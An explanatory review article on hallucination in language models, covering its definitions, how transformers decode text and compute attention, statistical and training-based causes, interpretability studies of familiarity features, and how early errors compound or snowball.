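# Hallucination in language-model decoding and its proposed link to unsmooth self-attention

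## What hallucination is and how a language model writes text

A hallucination is fluent output that is presented as fact but is false or not supported by the source material. Chatbots have cited court cases that never happened, and image-captioning programs mention benches that are not in the photograph. The programs behind these errors are language models, large neural networks that take in a text and continue it one small piece at a time. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer's central calculation, self-attention, sets how much each earlier piece of the text contributes to what comes next.

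Several research groups have proposed that hallucination is associated with unsmooth self-attention, but they mean different things by "smooth", and some of their findings conflict. To judge the proposal, readers need to know fairly precisely what counts as a hallucination and roughly what the model computes while it writes.

### Unsupported and untrue

An answer can meet either condition in the definition without meeting the other. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) gives an example in which a document in the prompt lists 2001 as the year Google was founded. If the model answers 1998, its answer is true but contradicts the document. An answer of 2001 would be faithful to the document but factually wrong.

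A contextual hallucination is output that the supplied document, image or prompt does not support, whether or not it is true. A factual hallucination is output that is false about the world, and it usually comes from the model's memory, meaning what training stored in its parameters. The 1998 answer is only a contextual hallucination. Which kind matters more depends on the job. Someone summarizing a contract wants the figures as they appear in it, even if they are misprints, while someone asking a trivia question wants the truth. The clause "as if it were sound" excludes fiction, though Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, allow for a gray zone because people sometimes welcome invented material when they are looking for ideas.

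Researchers have not used the word consistently. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace it to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. It was next used in summarization, where Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, counted any stretch of a summary that the document does not support, true or not. For example, a BBC journalist's summary of their own article on the London mayoral race contains a hallucination under this definition, because it dates the election to 2016 and the article never does. Three annotators checked each of 2,500 one-sentence summaries of 500 articles. They found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries, and over 90% of the unsupported material was false. This may not hold for today's models, which are far stronger than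 those of 2020. Maynez and colleagues also use "factual hallucination" for an unsupported addition that happens to be true, which is the reverse of what most people would now take it to mean.

Maynez and colleagues' other pair of terms has also changed meaning. They call a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresents material in the document and extrinsic if it brings in material from outside it. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, keeps both terms but uses "extrinsic" to mean inconsistent with the model's training data. Suppose a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked in December 2024 where the latest Summer Olympics took place, and it answers Tokyo. Paris hosted the 2024 Games, so the answer is a factual hallucination if judged by whether it is true. Bang and colleagues do not call it a hallucination, because it agrees with everything in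 the training data.

They reasonably argue that the truth about the world can be hard to pin down or controversial, whereas the training data is a fixed reference. But outsiders can seldom see the training data, so Bang and colleagues assume that it includes Wikipedia. They also ask about things that do not exist, such as a made-up Hong Kong bookstore, because any confident description of them must be invented.

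*A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) divides hallucinations into two types, factuality and faithfulness. These are close to the factual and contextual kinds, but faithfulness also covers output that doesn't follow instructions or that contradicts the model's earlier working, such as deriving 2x = 8 and then concluding that x = 3.

Liu and colleagues propose a single definition meant to cover all of these. They argue that every definition assumes a reference world that fixes what is true, the model's view of that world, and a policy for settling conflicts between sources. An output then hallucinates if at least one of its claims is false under that reference and policy. In their example, a prompt gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The reply is a hallucination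 if the prompt is the reference, but correct if the real world is. The scheme is useful mostly because it makes anyone who reports "40% fewer hallucinations" state what they checked against. It fits the older definitions less easily than Liu and colleagues suggest. Their formula doesn't count a claim as a hallucination if its truth is unknown, and unsupported additions to a summary are often claims of this kind. The formula covers them only if one stipulates that the document is complete, so that whatever it leaves out is false.

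"Confabulation" and "fabrication" are often used in place of "hallucination". In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) reserve "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, changing from one run to the next. Huang and colleagues use "fabrication" for claims that can't be verified against the real world, such as the claim that building the Eiffel Tower drove the "Parisian tiger" to extinction.

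### One step of writing

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list of tens of thousands or more. If the text so far is "The dog chased the", the model has four tokens to read. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (4,096 in a small Llama 3 model from Meta). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. That Llama model has 32 layers, and the original transformer, described in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), had six in its decoder.

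In each layer, attention first adds to every vector a blend of information from the tokens up to that point. Then a feed-forward network, originally two matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear function between them, processes each vector separately. Both add their result to the vector rather than replacing it. Attention is the only part of the layer that moves information between tokens. The year in a document can reach the answer only through attention, which is why people who study contextual hallucination tend to look at attention first. But the feed-forward networks come afterwards and can outweigh what attention added, so attention is not necessarily the cause of every such error.

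After the last layer only the vector at the final position matters for the next token. The model multiplies it by one more matrix and gets a logit, a raw score, for every token on the list. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. With logits z₁, z₂ and so on, and a setting τ called the temperature, the probability of token i is

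pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, works through a toy case with only three possible next tokens: "cat" with a logit of 2.0, "ball" with 1.0 and "car" with 0.1. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities come to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. Halving the temperature to 0.5 sharpens them to 0.86, 0.12 and 0.02, and doubling it to 2 flattens them to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.19. (Krishnamurthy prints slightly different figures for these last two temperatures; the ones here are what the formula gives.)

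Then the program picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so at a temperature of 1 it picks "car" about one time in ten. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding. Many systems trim the list before they draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold, such as 0.9. The program adds the chosen token to the end of the text and repeats the procedure on five tokens, then six, until the model produces an end marker or the text reaches a length limit. This process is called auto-regressive decoding, and it has no step for going back and deleting a token.

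Text generation has no step that checks whether a claim is true. Softmax gives the probability that a token comes next, and a false continuation can have a high probability, for reasons that lie mostly in training. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, sometimes names the right variant of a protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D, under identical instructions. Sampling produces this variation when the two tokens have similar probabilities. Greedy decoding would make the model give the same answer every time, and that answer would be wrong if the wrong token were slightly more probable.

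### Inside attention

Attention runs in parallel units called heads, and each head has three learned matrices of its own. Multiplying a token's vector by these matrices gives three shorter vectors, the query, the key and the value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score for how well the two match. The value is what a token passes on if the match is good. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, a whole head fits on one line:

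Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Here d is the length of a query or key, and softmax acts on each row separately. The same function turns logits into probabilities, but the temperature setting does not affect its use here.

To explain the division by √d, Vaswani and colleagues note that if the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With d = 64, as in the original transformer, scores would typically be about 8 away from zero, and their exponentials would put nearly all the weight on one token. Vaswani and colleagues suspect that this leaves softmax in a region where training barely changes its output. Dividing by √d returns the typical score size to about 1.

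Self-attention also uses a causal mask, which limits each token to drawing on itself and earlier tokens. Before softmax, the model sets the score between a token and any later token to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so later tokens get no weight. Without the mask, the model could during training copy the token it is supposed to predict, and would not learn to predict it.

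Suppose a head has d = 4, so that √d = 2, and the last token of "The dog chased the" has the query (2, 1, 0, 0).

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| dog | (2, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.58 |
| chased | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.21 |
| the | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.13 |

The exponentials add up to 12.76, and dividing each by that total gives the weights in the last column. Those four weights are an attention row. If the tokens have the values (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0), the head's output is the weighted sum 0.08 × (0, 0) + 0.58 × (0, 1) + 0.21 × (1, 1) + 0.13 × (1, 0) = (0.34, 0.79). Without the division by 2, the weight on "dog" would have been 0.83 instead of 0.58. The tokens would rank in the same order, but the row would be much more peaked. Researchers measure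 how peaked a row is with attention entropy.

Two features of this toy row also make real rows harder to interpret. The weights always sum to one, so some tokens receive weight even when no earlier token is relevant. And "The" receives 8% of the weight but contributes nothing, because its value is zero. A method that uses only the weights can therefore misjudge how much a token influences the output.

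Stacking the rows of all four tokens gives the head's attention matrix, in which the mask sets every entry above the diagonal to zero. The top row is always (1, 0, 0, 0) because the first token can attend only to itself. The original transformer had eight heads in each attention layer. It joined their outputs end to end and multiplied the result by another matrix to produce a full-length vector. The small Llama 3 model has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so a single text produces 1,024 attention matrices. Some can be flat while others are sharply peaked. Anyone who describes a model's attention as unsmooth therefore has to specify which heads they mean or how they averaged over them.

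A dot product doesn't account for word order, so the model must also encode each token's position. Many current models rotate the queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, which makes the score depend on how far apart two tokens are. The worked row leaves out position.

As the model writes, each new token adds a row to the bottom of every attention matrix. The earlier rows don't change, because the causal mask prevents later tokens from altering the vectors of earlier ones. The model can therefore compute each token's key and value once and store them in the KV cache. At the next step, it computes a query, key and value for only the newest token, adds the key and value to the cache, and uses the query to attend to everything in it. The work per step and the size of the cache still grow with the length of the text. According to Krishnamurthy, the cache can fill several gigabytes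 for a large model and a long text. The cache is also a convenient place to intervene, since removing or altering an entry changes the information available to every later token.

A vision-language model uses a separate network to turn an image into a series of vectors, each the same length as a token vector, and places them in the sequence alongside the text. Attention then runs over both, so one can measure how much of a row's weight falls on the image.

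### Two ways of keeping score

A hallucination detector scores each answer, with higher scores for more suspicious answers. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random hallucinated answer scores higher than a random sound one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The method of Farquhar and colleagues, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, had an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of task and model, against 0.691 for a simpler measure that ignores meaning. Where hallucinations are rare, even a detector with a high AUROC can flag more sound answers than hallucinated ones.

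*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHAIR, the usual measure of hallucination in image captions. CHAIRi is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image, and CHAIRs is the share of captions that mention at least one such object. One caption in the paper reads "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but the photograph has no bench. One of the three mentioned objects is therefore wrong, which gives a CHAIRi of 0.33, and the caption counts as hallucinated, which gives a CHAIRs of 1.

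CHAIR covers only 80 kinds of everyday object from a standard image collection, so a wrong color or an invented action does not affect the score. Scores also depend on caption length. The captioning models that Rohrbach and colleagues tested wrote single sentences, and between 7.4% and 17.7% of their captions on the standard test set included an absent object. Current papers request far more text. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for example, requests a detailed description and allows up to 512 tokens, which leaves much more room for at least one mistake, so scores obtained under different length limits are not comparable. A model can also lower its CHAIR score by mentioning fewer objects, so *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) also reports recall, the share of the objects in the image that the caption mentions.

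## Why training leaves a model ready to make things up

Developers train a language model in two stages. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to each next token in a very large collection of text. The result is a base model, which continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, using example conversations and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a high score. Both stages encourage fabrication for reasons unrelated to the shape of attention, so attention could explain at most part of the problem.

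### Facts that the training text doesn't settle

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a well-trained base model must get a certain share of "arbitrary" facts wrong. An arbitrary fact is one the model can't work out for itself, such as what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 isn't arbitrary, because a model can work it out even if that comparison never appeared in training.

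That share depends on how many facts appear exactly once in the training text. The reasoning uses a statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a training set mentions ten birthdays: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two private citizens once each. Two of the ten mentions are one-offs, so Turing's method estimates a 20% chance that the next mention will be of someone who isn't in the set. The estimate is very crude with ten mentions, but it becomes accurate as the set grows.

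The missing person's birthday could be any of 365 dates, and the model has nothing to go on. It could still avoid a mistake by not giving a date, so the proof needs a further assumption, calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days that had a 30% forecast. A text generator is calibrated, in Kalai and Vempala's sense, if the statements to which it gives a certain probability turn up in real text about that often. Obituaries give dates and seldom admit ignorance. A model that matches them will therefore also give dates, including for people it has never come across, and it will be wrong 364 times in 365. Roughly, then,

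hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration

with further terms that are small when the training set is large and false statements greatly outnumber true ones. It is easy to misread this as a claim that models get wrong the facts they saw once. They may well have memorized those. The one-off facts matter because they indicate how many others the training text missed.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives the bound again from a more general argument and extends it to cover prompts and "I don't know" answers. Producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones, so a generator must make mistakes where nobody could tell them apart.

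To make this precise, let V be the set of valid outputs and E the set of plausible but wrong ones, with |V| and |E| their sizes. Set a test in which half the examples come from real text and half are random picks from E. The language model can serve as the classifier: accept an output as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and reject it otherwise. Then

generator's error rate ≥ 2 × classifier's error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

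where δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often real text falls among the accepted outputs and how often the model's own text does.

The proof considers two ways the classifier can fail. It can accept a wrong output, which means the model produces that output with a probability above 1/|E|. It can also reject valid text. If it rejects 30% of real text, a calibrated model draws about 30% of its own text from the rejected outputs. Each rejected output has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones have a combined probability of at most |V|/|E|, and errors must make up the rest of that 30%. The factor of 2 appears because valid and wrong examples each make up half of the test.

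For birthdays, Kalai and colleagues work the bound out in full. Each person has one right date, 364 wrong ones and the option of "I don't know", which counts as valid. If a training set has N examples, and a share s of them are the only example about their person, then with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If s = 20% and N = 100 million, the second term is about half a percentage point and the third about one and a half, so the model gets at least 18% of birthdays wrong, minus δ. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model comes close to this bound, with an error rate of about 20% here, so the bound is nearly the best possible. At N = 10,000, the third term alone would be 90 percentage points, making the bound negative and therefore useless, but language models train on far more data than that.

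The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that questions arrive in the same proportions as in training. Kalai and colleagues point out that dropping these assumptions would probably increase hallucination. The theorem also assumes that each answer is random and independent of everything else, and dropping that assumption could reduce hallucination. For example, a person's name gives some clue to their nationality, so a model can do better than chance on the birthplaces of people who do not appear in its training text.

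The 2023 result also holds less generally than its title suggests. According to *Innovation* (2026), the general form of the bound becomes vacuous once the training set is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. Kalai and Vempala avoid this with an added regularity assumption, roughly that no unseen statement is far more probable than the others. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship experimentally and found that its coefficients vary considerably with the model and the data. They kept to the qualitative claim that hallucination rises with the number of one-off facts and falls with miscalibration, which seems about as much as the result supports.

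Calibration is the assumption that matters most for the models people actually use. It is reasonable for base models, because if a model gave the accepted outputs too little probability overall, scaling up their probabilities would improve its training score, and training would tend to make that change. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but much less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, but it would imitate human text very poorly.

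This argument doesn't depend on the transformer, so no change to attention, whether it made the matrices smoother or rougher, could take a calibrated model below the bound. But the bound covers only factual hallucination about arbitrary facts. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to err on facts that appear many times in training, such as the titles of published papers, although models have been notorious for inventing titles. They also find none for contextual hallucination, because the source is available and a checker could filter out contradictions.

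Errors of these kinds need another explanation, which the 2025 paper gives under the heading of poor models. Its example is a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the two before it. After "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He", a trigram model must choose between "her mind" and "his mind" based only on "out of", so across the two sentences it must be wrong at least half the time. A transformer's input includes the pronoun, but if attention failed to carry that information to the last position, the transformer would do no better than the trigram model.

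A model can also be poor for reasons other than its attention. In May 2025, the model DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in each of ten trials. Kalai and colleagues attribute this partly to tokens, because the model receives the word as something like D/EEP/SEE/K rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

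### Grading that rewards a guess

A model can still make up a birthday after post-training, even though post-training can teach it to say that it doesn't know. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, none of them in the right season.

Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses someone's birthday at random can expect 1/365 of a point, while one that answers "I don't know" gets zero. Under this rule, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model's confidence. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give it partial credit, though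 possibly less than for a fair answer containing a hallucination.

They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. The expected score from answering is then p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), where p is the model's probability of being right, and this is positive only if p is above t. At a threshold of 0.9, a mistake loses nine points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would lose one point on average by answering, while one with a 95% chance would gain half a point. They want the established benchmarks to adopt this scoring, because a separate hallucination test has little effect if every other test rewards bluffing. In May 2026 *Nature* published a version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

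The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how much hallucination the grading causes, and the 2025 paper doesn't measure how far benchmark scores influence post-training. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes the link more concrete in the case where developers use GSM8K, a set of school math problems, as the reward in reinforcement learning. Any response without the number in the answer key earns zero, so training never reinforces an admission of ignorance. The same paper notes that the argument is stronger for multiple-choice questions, where a blind guess has a decent chance of being right, than for open questions.

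The main objection is that better incentives wouldn't help, because a model can't tell when to abstain. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that a transformer has no mechanism for detecting that it lacks grounds for an answer, and that it produces "I don't know" only when the context resembles those where it saw the phrase in training. This looks too strong, because in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), a model trained with a reward that didn't punish "I don't know" abstained mostly on questions it would otherwise have got wrong. The model must already have had some usable signal of when it was likely to be wrong.

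### Common associations that outweigh the right ones

Models also make mistakes when the prompt contains the deciding information. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (Sun, Gai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt about a successful singer who was born in New York and whose name begins with "El". Elvis Crespo would fit, but the open model Olmo-7B tends to write "Elton John", who was not born in New York. Adding a sentence saying that the singer never watched *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" even more likely, although it doesn't help identify the singer. John wrote songs for the film, and the two names often appear together.

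Sun and colleagues build a general account on cases like this. They use the word subsequence for any selection of tokens from a text that keeps their order, whether or not the tokens are adjacent. The association between an input subsequence s and an output subsequence o is

Ψ(o, s) = log [ P(o in the output, given s in the input) / P(o in the output) ]

If a name appears in 1% of all outputs but in 20% of those where the input contains a certain phrase, the ratio is 20 and Ψ is about 3. If we assume that subsequences occur independently, the associations of all the subsequences in the prompt add up. The model hallucinates when the total for a wrong continuation exceeds the total for the right one. If the wrong total is much larger, the model makes the mistake confidently. If both totals are close to zero, as they would be for a very rare fact, the choice is nearly random.

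The independence assumption is false for language ("York" often follows "New", for example), and Sun and colleagues offer this part as intuition, not rigorous proof. They also suggest why wrong associations can prevail. In a simplified model of training, the correction an association receives is proportional to how often its subsequence occurs in the data. Common patterns therefore get strong corrections and rare ones get hardly any, even when the rare ones are badly off. This agrees with Kalai and Vempala's account, in which rare facts are the vulnerable ones.

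Sun and colleagues look for the words behind a particular hallucination by making 512 variants of the prompt, with random tokens replaced by similar ones, and checking which tokens are present when the hallucination comes back. They start with single tokens and add one at a time, keeping the 20 best combinations at each stage. In one case, GPT-4o was asked to summarize a paper from a web link and instead described the much more famous paper that introduced the Adam training algorithm. They traced this to fragments of the link. GPT-4o still named the Adam paper when random characters in several scripts replaced nearly everything else in the prompt.

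A larger test used prompts from HALoGEN, a hallucination benchmark, in areas such as biographies, scientific references and code package names. The researchers kept the half of each prompt that a method had marked as important, filled in the rest in four different ways, and counted how often the same hallucination returned. With their own method, it returned 46.5% of the time on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 42.5% on Olmo-7B. When they used attention weights to choose which tokens to keep, it returned 19.8% and 24.0% of the time.

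This comparison somewhat favors their method, because it selects tokens that bring the hallucination back across many contexts, and the test measures the same thing. The rival methods are designed to explain one output in one context. Even so, attention scored low. The tokens with the most attention weight were often not the ones that reliably produced the error, so it is risky to infer the cause of a hallucination from attention weights.

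Olmo's pretraining data is public, so Sun and colleagues could also look for the associations there. In a corpus of about 400 million documents, they counted how often the hallucinated phrase occurred in documents containing its trigger. These frequencies correlated at 0.72 with how reliably the trigger produced the hallucination. This is good evidence that the associations come from the training text, though retraining a model without the documents that contain both the trigger and the phrase would be a more direct test.

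Attention still matters in this account. In Sun and colleagues' formula for the last layer, the logit of each candidate token is a sum of stored associations, each multiplied by a scaling factor that depends on attention. If a head gives little weight to "born in New York", the association with Elvis Crespo counts for less. But a model can attend to the right words and still produce the wrong name because the competing association is stronger. Correcting the attention weights would help only with errors caused by misplaced attention.

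### A familiarity signal that misfires

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found something like the mechanism that *Incentives or Ontology?* says is absent. They looked inside Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, using sparse autoencoders. These are auxiliary networks that break a model's internal vectors down into features, many of which correspond to a recognizable concept. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

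Some features in the middle layers became active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones. The same features worked for all four types of entity. A feature for unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan" and to the nonexistent Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", but not to Michael Jordan.

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affect behavior by artificially strengthening them and asking the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline to answer almost every time, and blocking it made the model decline far less often than normal. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly on average, but it did make the model invent facts about a made-up player, Wilson Brown, whom it had otherwise declined to discuss. They had found these features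 in the base model, so post-training seems to have linked refusal to an existing distinction between known and unknown names.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, describe how such a connection can work in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. Asked to continue "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" as plain text, the model wrote "Pickleball". Asked the same thing as an assistant, it apologized and said it had no definite record of him. They traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. A question about Michael Jordan activates features for known names and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball". When Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, the model named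 a sport more or less at random, in one case chess.

This design can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact isn't. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous deep-learning paper that he did not write. The known-name features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they held back the "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the known-name features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher on their team. Recognizing Karpathy's name was thus enough for the model to start answering without knowing the answer, and a plausible title was then the natural continuation.

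These are case studies, and Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, and turning on the unknown-name features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question. They think they have found only part of the mechanism. The method also takes the attention weights as given, so it can't show whether attention contributed to the misfire.

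*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a broader study, supports the same conclusion. It tested ten newer models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions, including questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer. Its measure, taken just before the model writes its first token, is the highest logit of any token that couldn't begin an "I don't know" minus the highest logit of any token that could. A positive difference means that the model leans towards answering. This difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, so the models clearly have some information about which questions are answerable. Yet they leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions.

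Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to about 5% of each model's attention heads and feed-forward networks. Components in the earlier layers make the model increasingly likely to answer, and later ones counteract this, often too weakly. A small classifier that read these components directly made the right choice 12 percentage points more often than the models did by default. About three-quarters of the components were attention heads, so attention is heavily involved in the decision, but this doesn't show whether the heads' matrices were smooth.

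Ferrando and colleagues found that certain attention heads in Gemma extract facts about a name and move them to the final position. These heads put more weight on a known name than on an unknown one. Strengthening the unknown-name feature lowered that weight even for a famous person, and strengthening the known-name feature raised it. The attention pattern therefore depended at least partly on whether the model recognized the name. A researcher who compared attention in sound and hallucinated answers would find a real difference, but making the heads attend more to an unknown name such as "Wilson Brown" could not supply a birthday that training never provided.

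## How an early error shapes the rest of the text

Training can give a false continuation a high probability, and auto-regressive decoding adds a further problem because every token the model picks becomes input for all later steps. In pretraining, the model predicts each token from existing text, but when it writes, it relies on its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Small mistakes may add up over a long text, and a single early mistake may also lead to others.

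### The compounding argument

Suppose each token has a probability e of being a mistake, whatever came before it, and that no later token can repair the damage. A text of n tokens is then sound with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

which shrinks quickly as the text gets longer:

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
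| 0.01% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this argument in a 2023 debate, using a slide that described auto-regressive language models as "doomed". He repeated the verdict in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. A model with an error rate of e per step has an even chance of making no mistake over ln(0.5)/ln(1 − e) steps, which is about 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 693 at 0.1%. Cutting the error rate to a tenth therefore allows a text about ten times as long with the same chance of no mistake.

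Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether its assumptions fit real systems. One objection is that most tokens carry little risk. According to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), only about 9% of tokens are "key" ones, such as facts and logical operators, while grammar and context largely determine the rest. But concentrating the errors on key tokens doesn't by itself make a long text more likely to be sound. At an error rate of 1%, a text of 1,000 tokens contains ten mistakes on average. If mistakes fall only on its 90 key tokens, each of those has an 11% risk, and the chance of a sound text is still well under 0.01%. That chance improves only if the risk per key token is below 11%, or if key tokens become rarer as the text goes on, since the chance of a mistake levels off when their number does.

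Whether mistakes are independent matters more. If they come in clusters of ten, the same 1,000-token text has one cluster on average, and about 37% of texts have none. The average number of mistakes is the same as when they are independent, but far more texts are free of mistakes, and the rest contain more of them on average.

The evidence on whether one mistake leads to another varies by task. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people, then split them into single facts and checked each one against Wikipedia and, if necessary, Google results. A fact was slightly more likely to be false if the one before it was false (a correlation of about 0.1), but there was no significant link between facts further apart. They also planted errors, such as moving Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July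 14, 1943, and had GPT-4o continue from there. The share of true facts in the second sentence fell from 92.0% to 91.5%, while the share across everything after the first sentence rose from 90.8% to 91.2%.

Sinha and colleagues found a much stronger effect in a bookkeeping task. They gave models a list of five-letter words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the conversation history with a chosen share of wrong answers. The more mistakes the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total properly, even if that total was wrong, so the decline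 wasn't just due to carrying a wrong total forward. Larger models handled long histories better, but they were no less sensitive to errors in them.

These results are compatible because little in a biography depends on the subject's birth date, whereas earlier wrong sums serve as examples of how to do the next one incorrectly. A planted error about the subject's profession might have done more harm to the biographies.

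A model can't delete a token, but it can write that it made a mistake and then give the right answer, so the assumption that nothing gets repaired is also too strong. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found that language models partly recover from bad openings, and that the loss of quality doesn't grow with the length of the opening. However, *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often leave a mistake in their own output uncorrected when they would fix the same mistake in a user's message. Adding the word "But" after the mistake more than tripled average accuracy on one set of math problems, to 61%, which shows that the models were able to correct the mistake but often failed to start doing so.

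### Snowballing in ChatGPT and GPT-4

An explanation depends on the answer it is meant to support, so a wrong answer at the start can do more damage than a wrong birth date. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested this on GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions that, in theory, a transformer can't reliably answer in one step:

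- whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime
- whether any US senator represented a certain state and attended a certain college
- whether a list of 12 one-way flights connects two cities.

The right answer was always yes in the first set and always no in the other two. A model that answered incorrectly would then have to support its answer with a specific false claim, such as a factorization or a flight that isn't on the list.

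ChatGPT began 98% of its answers with "Yes" or "No", and GPT-4 began 96% that way. ChatGPT was wrong on 60% of the questions and GPT-4 on 83%, and every wrong answer came with a justification. In one case, GPT-4 answered that 9,677 isn't prime because it equals 13 × 745 (which is 9,685). When asked separately, it answered that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. Zhang and colleagues call this a snowballed hallucination, meaning a false claim that a model makes in support of an earlier mistake but rejects when given the claim alone. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its false claims in this way, and ChatGPT rejected about two-thirds.

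The error rates are a poor measure of the models' general ability, because a model that leaned towards "No" on every prime would fail nearly the whole set. The 87% is more informative, since ignorance can't explain a claim that the model can refute. Sun and colleagues attribute snowballing to learned associations, arguing that wrong text already in the context makes the false continuation more likely, as the mention of *The Lion King* did for Elton John.

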